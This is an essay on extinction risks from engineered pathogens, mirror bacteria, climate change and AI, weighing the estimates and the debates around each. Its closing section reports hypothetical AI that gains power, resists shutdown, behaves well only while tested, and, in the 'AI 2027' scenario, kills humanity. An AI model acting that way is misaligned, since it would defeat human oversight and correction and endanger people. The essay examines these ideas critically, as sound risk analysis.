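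On 17 October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. Such work is called "gain-of-function" research, a vague term that also covers much harmless biology. One group of scientists, the Cambridge Working Group, wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was an objective assessment of the risks and benefits. Another, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that researchers could do the work safely and that nobody could reliably predict its benefits.

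The benefits of most basic research are hard to estimate, but this helps the case for experiments on pandemic pathogens less than its defenders supposed. If nobody can estimate the benefits, nobody can show that they outweigh the chance of a pandemic. Society can afford to fund many experiments with uncertain benefits in most fields because a failure wastes only money, whereas an accident with a pandemic pathogen would also harm people who never agreed to take part.

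The pause ended for health department projects on 19 December 2017, when NIH issued its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). A new framework required review above the level of the funding agency. By then, fears of lab accidents and deliberate attacks had merged. InterAksyon's *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* (2017) traced the pause to safety breaches, then described the worry as biological warfare or terrorism.

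Epstein counts only four proposals reviewed under the new framework in seven years. But in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said that their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution, and others may have misunderstood the definition, but if they did understand it, most of this research was escaping review.

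### Genome editing and horsepox

American intelligence officials were more concerned about foreign countries. In February 2016 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, included genome editing in the section on weapons of mass destruction in his annual threat assessment, alongside North Korea's nuclear tests and chemical attacks in Syria (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2016). According to the entry, research in countries with different regulatory or ethical standards from the West's "probably increases the risk" of harmful biological agents, and "deliberate or unintentional misuse" might have far-reaching security consequences.

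ABC7 News told viewers in San Francisco that genome editing had appeared in the assessment for the first time and that officials were worried about terrorists. The entry does not mention terrorists, and its contents were less alarming than its placement. It is one paragraph long and partly about editing human embryos. According to the entry, technical limits would probably continue to frustrate researchers.

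In 2017 it emerged that a University of Alberta team led by the virologist David Evans had recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox believed to be extinct in nature. The team published its work in January 2018. A small American drug company had paid for the project, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics worried less about horsepox itself than about the demonstration that such a virus could be recreated. Smallpox has been gone from nature since the 1970s, and the world's protection from it depends partly on nobody being able to bring it back. Evans's defenders replied that specialists had known for years that this was possible.

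They had a point, but showing that something is possible can still change who tries it. The episode also showed how little the American rules covered. The funding pause applied only to federal money and to three kinds of virus, none of them a poxvirus, while this project was privately funded and took place in Canada. Every American policy Epstein reviews is also limited to federally funded work. Congress could have removed that limit when it legislated on the subject in 2022, but chose not to.

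### Putting a number on it

Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried to estimate the chance of extinction from biological weapons and dangerous research. No event on that scale is on record, so they used three methods and warned that all three gave only rough guesses.

The simplest way to estimate the risk was to ask people. An informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford asked participants how likely various disasters were to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 0.05% for a natural pandemic and 2% for an engineered one. Nobody had tested whether the participants were good at estimating probabilities, and people who attend such a conference are likely to take its subject seriously.

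The next method started with laboratories. A risk assessment that the US government commissioned during the funding pause, by the company Gryphon Scientific, had put the yearly chance of a global pandemic from an accident in American research on enhanced pathogens at between 0.002% and 0.1%. Gryphon thought deliberate misuse about as serious as accidents, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled the figure. They assumed that the United States does a quarter of such research and multiplied by four to cover the world. Finally, they assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to an existential catastrophe:

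(0.002% to 0.1%) × 2 × 4 × 1/10,000 = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁷ per year.

Their last method extrapolated from the death tolls of past attacks and wars. Deaths from terrorism and war roughly follow a power law, so each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by a constant factor, which is about three for attacks with chemical and biological weapons. If this pattern holds for even the largest attacks, the chance that an attack kills more than five billion people is (5 × 10⁹)^−0.5, or about 1 in 70,000. If there is one attack a year, and a one-in-ten chance that five billion deaths would eventually lead to extinction, the yearly risk of extinction is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶.

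A new war starts roughly every two years, and about one war in 10,000 would kill more than five billion people. If biological weapons were responsible for a tenth of these extreme cases, and a tenth of those ended in extinction, the risk of extinction from biological warfare would be 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year.

| Method | What it covers | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, 2008 | Engineered pandemics of any origin | 1 in 50 by 2100 |
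| Laboratory risk | Accidents and misuse in research on enhanced pathogens | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 per century |
| Power law, terrorism | Biological attacks by groups or individuals | 1 in 7,000 per century |
| Power law, war | Biological weapons used by states | 1 in 20,000 per century |

The highest of these figures is 12,500 times the lowest, partly because they measure different things. The laboratory model leaves out weapons programmes. The power-law models leave out accidents, and the paper presents terrorism and war as two ends of a range, although they are separate dangers whose risks would add up. Only the survey could take account of future technology, which most people who worry about engineered pandemics regard as the main problem. The philosopher Toby Ord, who also tried to allow for future technology, later put the risk at 1 in 30 over the next century.

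The rest of the disagreement comes from assumptions with almost no evidence behind them. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their figure of one pandemic in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary". If they had chosen one in 100, the laboratory estimate would be a hundred times higher, and even its lowest value would exceed both power-law figures. For the power-law figures, they extrapolate from small attacks. Of the 42 bioterrorist incidents in the records they used, only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone, and those killed five people. The pattern may not continue to five billion deaths, a billion times as many. They then use a one-in-ten guess to account for all the obstacles to killing the last survivors.

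Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that this uncertainty is no reason to relax, because an estimate very close to zero can be too low by much more than it can be too high. This is reasonable, but it applies to almost any disaster someone can describe, including grey goo, so it is no basis for deciding which ones deserve attention.

They used the figures to ask whether prevention is worth the money. Suppose that spending $250 billion on health systems over a century reduced the extinction risk by 1% of its value, and that extinction would eliminate 10¹⁶ years of future life. Saving a year of life would then cost about 13 cents using the survey's 2% estimate, and about $1,600 using the bottom of the laboratory range. Even $1,600 is cheap, but the result depends on counting people who will not be born for hundreds of thousands of years. When they discounted future benefits at 5% a year, the laboratory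 model gave a cost between $330,000 and $16 million, much worse than ordinary health care. Somebody who cares mainly about people alive today would therefore need to believe a risk estimate closer to the survey's to find the spending worthwhile.

### After COVID-19

COVID-19 made laboratory accidents central to the debate. The pandemic began in Wuhan, home to an institute that studied and engineered related coronaviruses, partly with NIH money. Many virologists think the virus passed from bats to people through another animal at a market. Others suspect a laboratory leak. Epstein wrote in 2025 that no definitive evidence pointed either way.

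In July 2021 Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, the country's best-known infectious disease official, shouted at each other in a Senate hearing about whether the NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Epstein thinks both could be right because they used the term differently. Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, which the Wuhan research had done, while Fauci meant only work that required special review, which the NIH had decided the Wuhan research did not need. The NIH also said the viruses in the project were too genetically different from the pandemic virus to have produced it.

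COVID-19 also lowered the threshold for concern. The 2017 rules covered pathogens likely to be both highly contagious and highly virulent. After a virus that killed only a small fraction of the people it infected disrupted the whole world, the advisory board recommended including "moderately" contagious and virulent pathogens too. This makes sense for preventing pandemics but has less to do with extinction. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which passes the lower threshold for a global catastrophe but is about 0.2% of humanity.

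A new federal policy in May 2024 adopted much of the board's advice and closed several loopholes. It also dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle, which Epstein found surprising and hard to explain. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that halted federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and required officials to revise or replace the policy.

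### Mirror bacteria

The 2024 policy dealt with changes to existing pathogens. In December of that year, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) about an organism that would be built from scratch, the mirror bacterium. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed units and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. Evolution could not produce one, because it would have to flip all the molecules at once, but a laboratory eventually might.

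Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might barely respond to a mirror germ. The viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not attack it either. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people for a while, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

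A mirror bacterium would be a different kind of danger from a pandemic. It might live in soil and water and infect many species, so it would not have to pass from person to person and might still reach an island that turned away visitors. It would also threaten the survivors' food. It closely resembles the tough artificial "bacteria" that Drexler imagined in 1986, but biologists think they can see roughly how someone might build this one.

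Adamala and colleagues also think that making mirror bacteria would take at least a decade, large investments and major technical advances. To stop the work before then, they asked governments not to permit research aimed at making mirror bacteria, asked funders not to pay for it, and proposed controls on a few of the components it would require. They would allow work to continue on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines.

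The evidence is mostly theoretical, although experiments have shown that mirror proteins do not reliably provoke an immune response. A full test would require making a mirror bacterium. The warning carries weight because several of the scientists who wrote it had regarded making one as a long-term goal of their own research, and most had been sceptical of the danger at first. Think Global Health reports that many other researchers, funders and policymakers have since signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless new research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Its contributors now want governments to turn this restraint into lasting policy, because a promise among scientists would not stop a determined outsider.

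Researchers agreed about mirror bacteria far more easily than they had about bird flu, probably because they had less to give up. Fouchier and Kawaoka believed that their bird flu experiments would help protect people from a real virus. Almost everything that mirror bacteria might do for medicine can be done in other ways, and no one was yet running experiments on them that would have to stop.

### What AI adds

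AI has revived concern that terrorists could engineer a plague. Biology has long required skills that people learn in the laboratory, and a chatbot with expert knowledge might help a beginner do without a teacher. Language models already outperform experts on some written tests of biological knowledge, but those tests don't measure whether the models help people with hands-on laboratory work. The best evidence on that question comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

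In one study, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience each had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete a series of tasks that together stand in for making a virus. All of them had the internet, and half also had the leading AI models of mid-2025 with their biological safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

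The trial had too few successes, nine in total, to show that AI makes no difference. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Before the trial, a panel of specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. They badly overestimated both, but the ratio they expected, a little over two, is inside the interval. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

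Other results from the trial hint at a modest benefit from AI. The group with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is less reliable than the main result. Participants also didn't face several difficulties that a real attacker would, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

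Expert forecasts suggest a larger effect. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a difficult test of laboratory problem-solving, and fell back to 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted strong safeguards. Most of the specialists thought AI would not reach this level until after 2030, but the institute checked with the test's designers and found that a model released in April 2025 had already reached it.

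The specialists were clearly wrong about the date. With a few hundred more participants, the novice trial might have shown whether they were also wrong about the consequences. In any case, their forecast is about epidemics a hundred times smaller than the lowest threshold for a global catastrophe, and converting it into a chance of extinction would require another guess like those in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's models.

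AI developers have acted without waiting for better evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. Two months later OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological risk, also as a precaution. In June 2026 Anthropic went further, saying in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It judged that the model had not crossed its next threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. Outsiders can only partly check these companies' assessments of their own products. The threshold for novel weapons matters more for extinction risk than help for beginners does, because any disease now known would leave survivors,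 whoever released it.

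## Climate change as an extinction threat

Warnings about climate change often conflate three claims: that it is doing severe harm now, that it could cause a global catastrophe, and that it could kill everyone. The evidence of current harm is strong, but researchers disagree about how likely a global catastrophe is. Very few think warming could kill everyone directly, though some think it could make extinction from another cause more likely.

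The World Meteorological Organization put the average global temperature in 2024 at about 1.55°C above its late nineteenth-century level, making 2024 the first calendar year above 1.5°C. Researchers at Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine estimated that climate change caused about 16,500 of the 24,400 heat deaths in 854 European cities in the summer of 2025. These figures are rough because the researchers modelled the deaths from temperatures instead of counting death certificates. Europe can afford to adapt, but the worst harm falls on poor countries near the equator. In *Climate Change & Longtermism*, Halstead (2023) thinks a significant fraction of low- and middle-income countries may end up worse off than they are today.

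### How hot it could get

In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord divides the problem into how much carbon people emit, how much warming that carbon produces, and how much damage the warming does. He argues that the outlook for both emissions and warming has improved since he wrote *The Precipice* (2020).

Many of the direst studies assume an emissions pathway called RCP8.5, which involves burning a great deal of coal, and the world is now well below it. Halstead put the most likely warming under existing policies at about 2.7°C, with a 5% chance of 4°C, a level that had seemed likely some years earlier. He wrote in 2022, as the US Senate passed the most significant climate law in American history, and expected policies to get stronger. Congress has since repealed much of that law's support for clean energy. Even so, in November 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected 2.8°C of warming by 2100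 under existing policies, almost the same as Halstead's estimate.

How much warming a given amount of carbon produces depends on the equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Without feedbacks such as extra water vapour and changes in clouds, it would be about 1.2°C. For some forty years scientists thought the true figure probably lay between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific panel, narrowed this "likely" range to 2.5–4°C in its sixth assessment. "Likely" means at least a two-thirds chance. Since each doubling adds roughly the same amount of warming,

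eventual warming ≈ S × log₂(C ÷ 280),

where S is the sensitivity, C is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million (ppm), and 280 ppm is roughly the level before industry.

| Carbon dioxide | What would produce it | Eventual warming, old range | Eventual warming, new range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 ppm | Existing policies, by 2100 | 1.5–4.4°C | 2.4–3.9°C |
| 900 ppm | RCP8.5, by 2100 | 2.5–7.6°C | 4.2–6.7°C |
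| 1,600 ppm | Burning all recoverable fossil fuels | 3.8–11.3°C | 6.3–10.1°C |

The formula leaves out other greenhouse gases, and the full warming would take centuries. Sensitivity may also rise as the planet warms. About 56 million years ago, temperatures rose by 5°C while carbon dioxide rose by 70% to 100%, which suggests a sensitivity of around 5°C in that hotter world.

The new range makes both very good and very bad outcomes less likely, but Ord points out that most of the existential risk was in the very bad ones. He also notes that cutting emissions made the world safer, whereas the research on sensitivity only showed that the danger had been smaller than people feared. In a discussion of *The Precipice Revisited* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant, worried by a long run of unprecedented heat, suggested that the climate news might be better summarized as "mixed".

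### Why the direct routes fall short

The most plausible direct route to extinction is a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming puts more water vapour into the air, the vapour traps more heat, and the cycle continues until the planet is uninhabitable. According to the models Halstead reviewed, this would take at least 3,000 ppm of carbon dioxide, nearly twice the concentration that burning all recoverable fossil fuels could produce. The Earth has also been more than 17°C hotter several times, and life survived.

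Halstead worries more about losing clouds. In one model, the low clouds that shade much of the ocean break up at 1,200 to 1,300 ppm, adding 8°C to the 5°C of warming by that point. He thinks this might plausibly kill hundreds of millions of people. Under other assumptions, the threshold is anywhere from 1,400 to 2,200 ppm, and existing policies lead to about 550 ppm in 2100. But unlike a runaway greenhouse, the breakup is physically possible if the world abandons climate policy and keeps mining coal.

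Heat might also ruin farming. The philosopher William MacAskill considered 7–10°C of warming in *What We Owe the Future* (quoted in Schliesser, 2022, *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*). He expected enormous harm in the tropics but found it "hard to see how even this could lead directly to civilisational collapse", partly because farming would suffer less in temperate regions and could expand towards the poles. He admitted that nobody knows what such a world would be like, because most research stops below 5°C.

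Another candidate is the collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries warm water north. Northern Europe would have colder winters, and the monsoons that water West Africa and India would probably weaken. One study of Britain found that cropland would shrink from 32% of the country to 7%. With irrigation it would grow to 38%, but irrigation would cost more than £800 million a year and add only £79 million to the value of the harvest. Britain could pay for that, but poor farmers in the Sahel, south of the Sahara, could not. Drought in the Sahel between the late 1960s and the 1980s contributed to a famine that killed tens of thousands.

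Rising seas are even less likely to cause extinction. If the West Antarctic ice sheet collapsed, the sea might rise by five metres in a century and flood some of Asia's largest cities, but a rise of five centimetres a year would give people time to move. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also cite a literature review's argument that civilisation would survive biodiversity loss unless it was as extreme as 90%.

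Halstead built several models of how climate change could directly cause extinction and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time. Ord and MacAskill also think the risk is very low. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be, because Halstead's report was background research for MacAskill's book and MacAskill and Ord are old colleagues from Oxford. The main argument, which doesn't depend on their authority, is that extinction requires everyone everywhere to die, and a world hot enough to make the tropics unbearable would still have habitable land near the poles.

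### Climate Endgame and its critics

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known case for taking worse outcomes seriously. It calls the possibility of extinction "dangerously underexplored", though it does not claim that extinction is likely, and reports that IPCC assessments underrepresent warming of 3°C or more relative to its likelihood. It attributes this partly to the Paris Agreement, which drew attention to 1.5°C and 2°C, and partly to a scientific culture wary of sounding alarmist.

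"Climate Endgame" defines a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of humanity along with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. It lists famine, extreme weather, war and diseases carried by insects and other animals as the likely causes of death, and these could strike together. For example, a cyclone might knock out the electricity just before a deadly heatwave. On a fairly high emissions pathway, about 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070. Now 30 million do, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast.

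Kemp and colleagues also point out that climate change played a part in all five of the great mass extinctions and in the fall of several earlier societies. But Halstead finds no link in the geological record between warming and ecological disaster over the last 145 million years, and thinks that earlier disasters may have depended on how the continents were arranged at the time.

The 18% chance they give for climate sensitivity above 4.5°C, citing the sixth assessment, looks wrong. That assessment's likely range implies only about a one in six chance that sensitivity is above even 4°C. The 18% fits the old range much better.

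The journal published several replies. In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) agreed that researchers should study catastrophes but thought extreme scenarios already got too much attention. The highest emissions scenarios, which they consider implausible, made up about half of all scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on impacts. They also rejected the pathway behind the figure of 2 billion people, because it assumes a coal-dependent world with no climate policy. On a pathway they consider more plausible, warming would reach 2.1–3.5°C and cost roughly 2–15% of the world's economic output in 2100, while income per person would still more than double in most countries.

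Burgess and colleagues also warned that alarm can do harm. Fears of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s turned out to be exaggerated, but they contributed to forced sterilisation and China's one-child policy. Sri Lanka's sudden ban on synthetic fertilisers in 2021, prompted by concern about pollution, helped bring on an economic crisis.

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) answered in *Reply to Burgess et al* that counting scenarios does not show whether anyone has studied catastrophe. Both sides could be right, because a researcher can assume extreme emissions and calculate the effect on wheat yields without asking what happens to a country that runs out of wheat. The economic projections have a similar weakness. Farming is only a few per cent of world output, so a famine could look small in the total.

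The reply also argued that modest warming could be catastrophic, because disaster could arise from emissions, the climate's response, the impacts, fragile societies or bad human reactions. Even if each had a 99% chance of turning out all right, the chance of catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. This calculation is not very informative, because the 1% is an assumption and the formula treats each of the five as enough to cause a catastrophe by itself, when they are closer to steps in a single one. High emissions kill few people unless the climate responds strongly, and a harsh climate kills fewer people in a society that copes well. If a catastrophe required all five to go wrong, and they were independent, the same 1% would give a chance of one in 10 billion.

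Other critics were friendlier. In *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022) feared that a research programme about collapse would leave people hopeless and inactive, the fatalism version of extinction fatigue. They wanted research that helps communities of roughly 10,000 to a million people find their own solutions. Kemp and colleagues had already noted that studies of hopeful and fearful messages give mixed results, and *Reply to Bhowmik et al* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) denied that studying extremes conflicts with democratic action. Kelman (2022), in *Connecting disciplines and decades*, complained that the original paper overlooked decades of disaster research and used the idea of tipping points uncritically. A letter from the legal scholars J. B. Ruhl and Robin Kundis Craig prompted a reply about making the governance of extreme risks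 legitimate and democratic.

### From a failed harvest to a war

A risk factor makes other catastrophes more likely or worse without directly causing extinction. In *The Precipice*, Ord measures a risk factor by comparing the total existential risk we face with what it would be if the factor were as small as possible. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a major nuclear war this century is 10% without further warming and 11% with it, and that one such war in 100 would end in extinction. Warming would then add 1% × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000, to the risk of extinction. Most lists would count this added risk under nuclear war, which would make climate change look safer than it is, but counting it under both would inflate the total.

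Climate change could add to other dangers in several ways, but researchers most often link it to war through crop losses. There is good evidence that heat reduces harvests. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Michelle Tigchelaar and others estimated the chance that the four largest maize exporters would all lose more than a tenth of their crop in the same year. The chance was 7% with 2°C of warming and 86% with 4°C. (In the original study, these countries account for 87% of the world's maize exports, not 87% of production as *Climate Endgame* states.) The estimates assume that nobody breeds more heat-tolerant maize, so they probably overstate the danger.

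It is also fairly well established that simultaneous crop failures raise food prices, but how much hunger follows is harder to estimate. In projections that Halstead cites, the average person eats more than today even with 4°C of warming, because farming improves. But average consumption is a poor guide to a single terrible year, when exporting countries might ban exports and leave importers short of food.

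The evidence that hunger leads to civil conflict is disputed. Specialists agree that climate has so far contributed much less to civil conflict than poverty and weak government have, and that it is most likely to contribute more by damaging farming in poorer countries, but they disagree strongly about how much more. On whether civil conflict leads to war between countries, Halstead found some evidence that governments fighting their own citizens get into more military disputes with other countries, although the same underlying problems could cause both.

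The steps after that are conjecture. Halstead finds it difficult to see how climate change could do much to start a war between the United States and either Russia or China. A war between India and Pakistan is more plausible, but they have older reasons to fight. One research team estimates that a nuclear war between those two countries could kill more than 2 billion people, mainly through famine after smoke blocked the sunlight. Another team expects less smoke and a milder effect. Neither result is extinction, which would require a further step, such as a pandemic among the survivors.

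Halstead's best guess is that all the indirect routes together carry a 1 in 100,000 risk of existential catastrophe, and he could not get his estimate above 1 in 1,000. He warns that many of his inputs have almost no research behind them. Any one long chain of uncertain steps is unlikely to end in catastrophe, but there are many possible chains, and Kemp and colleagues are right that few people have tried to estimate their combined risk.

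Warming could also worsen the aftermath of another catastrophe. Survivors of a nuclear war would have to rebuild farming in a less hospitable climate. If countries had been cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, a war that stopped the spraying would also cause abrupt warming.

### Corals and currents

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change sustains itself, often irreversibly. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* warns that even 1.5°C of warming would probably activate several, and that one may set off another. In October 2025 the *Global Tipping Points Report*, led by Tim Lenton, who also co-wrote *Climate Endgame*, reported that warm-water coral reefs were already crossing theirs, which it put at about 1.2°C. Hundreds of millions of people depend on reefs for food or income, so losing them is a severe harm, but it would not lead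 to human extinction.

In February 2025, Jonathan Baker of the UK's Met Office and his colleagues reported that the AMOC weakened but did not collapse completely in any of 34 climate models, even under extreme conditions, because winds around Antarctica kept drawing deep water to the surface. That August, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues reported that in simulations that continued beyond 2100, the northern part of the circulation shut down in 70% of the runs with high emissions, 37% with intermediate emissions and 25% with low emissions. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because these percentages are shares of model runs, not probabilities, and the shutdown left a weak, shallow circulation in place. Still, the newer results make Halstead's figure of about 5% at 4°C of warming look too low, as he suspected it was. They strengthen the case that climate change could cause a global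 catastrophe, but they give much weaker support to the claim that it could cause extinction, since Halstead expected farming to remain viable worldwide even after a collapse.

### The Gates memo

On 28 October 2025, two weeks before the UN climate summit in Brazil, Bill Gates published a memo called "Three Tough Truths About Climate". Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, had spent billions of dollars on clean energy and global health. He wrote that climate change would have serious consequences, especially in the poorest countries, but "will not lead to humanity's demise". He argued that a "doomsday view" made people focus too much on near-term emissions, and he wanted governments to judge climate policy by how much it improved people's lives and to give more attention to health and farming. President Trump hailed the memo as an admission that Gates had been wrong about climate change, which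 Gates called a misreading.

Scientists mostly criticised the memo's emphasis, not its claim about extinction. Michael Mann, a climatologist at the University of Pennsylvania, said Gates had it backwards, because climate change was itself the greatest threat to developing countries. Michael Oppenheimer of Princeton thought opponents of climate action would misuse Gates's words. Kristie Ebi, a public health scientist and another author of *Climate Endgame*, agreed that the UN talks should focus on health and well-being, but thought Gates assumed technology would improve while the rest of the world stayed the same.

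Ebi's objection is the most important one for extinction risk. Gates had good reason to say that warming alone will not end humanity. But he also predicted that people would be able to live and thrive in most places for the foreseeable future, and that prediction depends on governments staying competent and at peace while harvests become less reliable. Trump made a different mistake in his response, treating a denial that climate change would end humanity as a denial that it was doing serious harm.

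## Why AI is said to differ from the other threats

Those who fear AI most think it could deliberately kill the last survivors, which is the hardest part of causing extinction through a plague or climate change. A plague might never reach a remote island, and a world too hot for people in the tropics would still have habitable land near the poles. In one ending of "AI 2027", a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, a superintelligent AI covers the prairies with factories and solar panels, secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, then sets them off. Drones kill the survivors in bunkers and on submarines.

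In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) quotes this passage with disbelief. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the forecast, has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

Fear of AI is almost as old as the computer. According to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from people. Less than a decade later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that nobody would be able to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives.

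### The argument, premise by premise

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways AI might cause extinction. People might misuse it, for example to design a pathogen, or AI systems might escape human control. Most of the literature is about loss of control. The argument that this is a risk has four premises: people can build AI that surpasses them, its goals may not match theirs, it would gain power and resist correction, and people could not recover.

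The case that AI will surpass people often relies on an idea the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. A machine able to improve its own design could use each improvement to make the next one. Whether this leads to an explosion in its abilities depends on how quickly the improvements get harder. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number will fit into two years. If each instead takes 10% longer than the one before, the first ten will take 16 years. OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to build AI that improves itself, but nobody knows which pattern it would follow.

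Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thinks the danger is remote. "We are very far away," he told the New York Times reporters Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*. He said he would worry far more about a virus escaping from a laboratory and killing millions than about an AI doing so. He may well be right about millions of deaths, but a virus would probably leave survivors, so the comparison doesn't settle the question of extinction. A remote danger could also still arrive. Even Marcus, one of the AI industry's best-known critics, accepts in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually. A slow arrival would help mainly by giving people more chances to find and fix their mistakes.

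The usual illustration of mismatched goals is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has objected that a superintelligent system would surely care about human values, such as not killing everyone. But a system could understand those values without sharing them, just as a swindler can understand what his victims value. A better objection is that Midas made a single wish, while today's AI models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and from people's reactions to their answers, and so pick up many ordinary constraints that nobody thought to write down.

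Developers can reward only the behaviour they observe in training, and a system that behaves well only because it is being tested may look just like one that would behave well anyway. According to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence's goals with what people want, and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

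Mismatched goals matter more because AI systems would have a use for power. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money and computing power, and a system can't achieve anything while it is switched off. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. That is true, but a system without that desire could still threaten people who are in the way of its goal.

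An AI system has reason to seize extra resources only if its goal makes that worth the trouble. A system that has to book a flight by Friday has little use for the world's computers, and trying to seize them would probably make it miss the deadline. Most tasks are like this. But companies are also trying to build systems that can run long, open-ended projects, for which extra resources would be more useful. People can shut down today's systems, but some experts worry that future ones will resist being shut down.

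Perhaps the hardest claim to establish is that people could not recover from an AI catastrophe. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares how two computer scientists reasoned about this on Lex Fridman's podcast. Roman Yampolskiy likened permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He said it would require the most complex software ever written to run without bugs for a century or more, and that a single failure could be irreversible. Yann LeCun expected countermeasures to keep pace, as they have with earlier technologies. He thought breakthroughs would spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and that people's own AI assistants would block manipulation as spam filters block junk mail.

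LeCun's answer works only if the defenders' AI is reliable, because having more AI assistants won't help if they have the same flaw as the attacker. Koçak and colleagues found that LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed about what AI can do now and that extinction would be unacceptable, but disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from failures. The same was broadly true of the podcast's other guests, although the study used language models to sort their arguments, and human coders checked only a sample of thirty speakers. Evidence can settle such disagreements more easily than disagreements about values, but the most useful evidence would have to come from systems that don't exist yet.

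Marcus instead objects that even if machines became superintelligent and wanted to take over, somebody would still have to explain how that would kill every human being, and he says he has never seen anyone do it well. Michael Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND examined three possible routes to extinction, through nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberate manipulation of the climate). They found that extinction "cannot be ruled out", but that anyone attempting it would have to overcome significant constraints. The *Los Angeles Times* column that reports this, *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), draws a more confident conclusion than they did.

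A common reply to Marcus is that a beginner at chess can predict that a grandmaster will win, but not how. This is a good reason to expect to lose a contest with a superintelligence, but a weaker reason to expect everyone to die, because in the physical world even a brilliant plan needs materials, energy and time. An AI would also depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so killing them too early would shut it down. In "AI 2027", the AI avoids this problem by building its factories first. If an AI took permanent control but left people alive, that would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, but not extinction.

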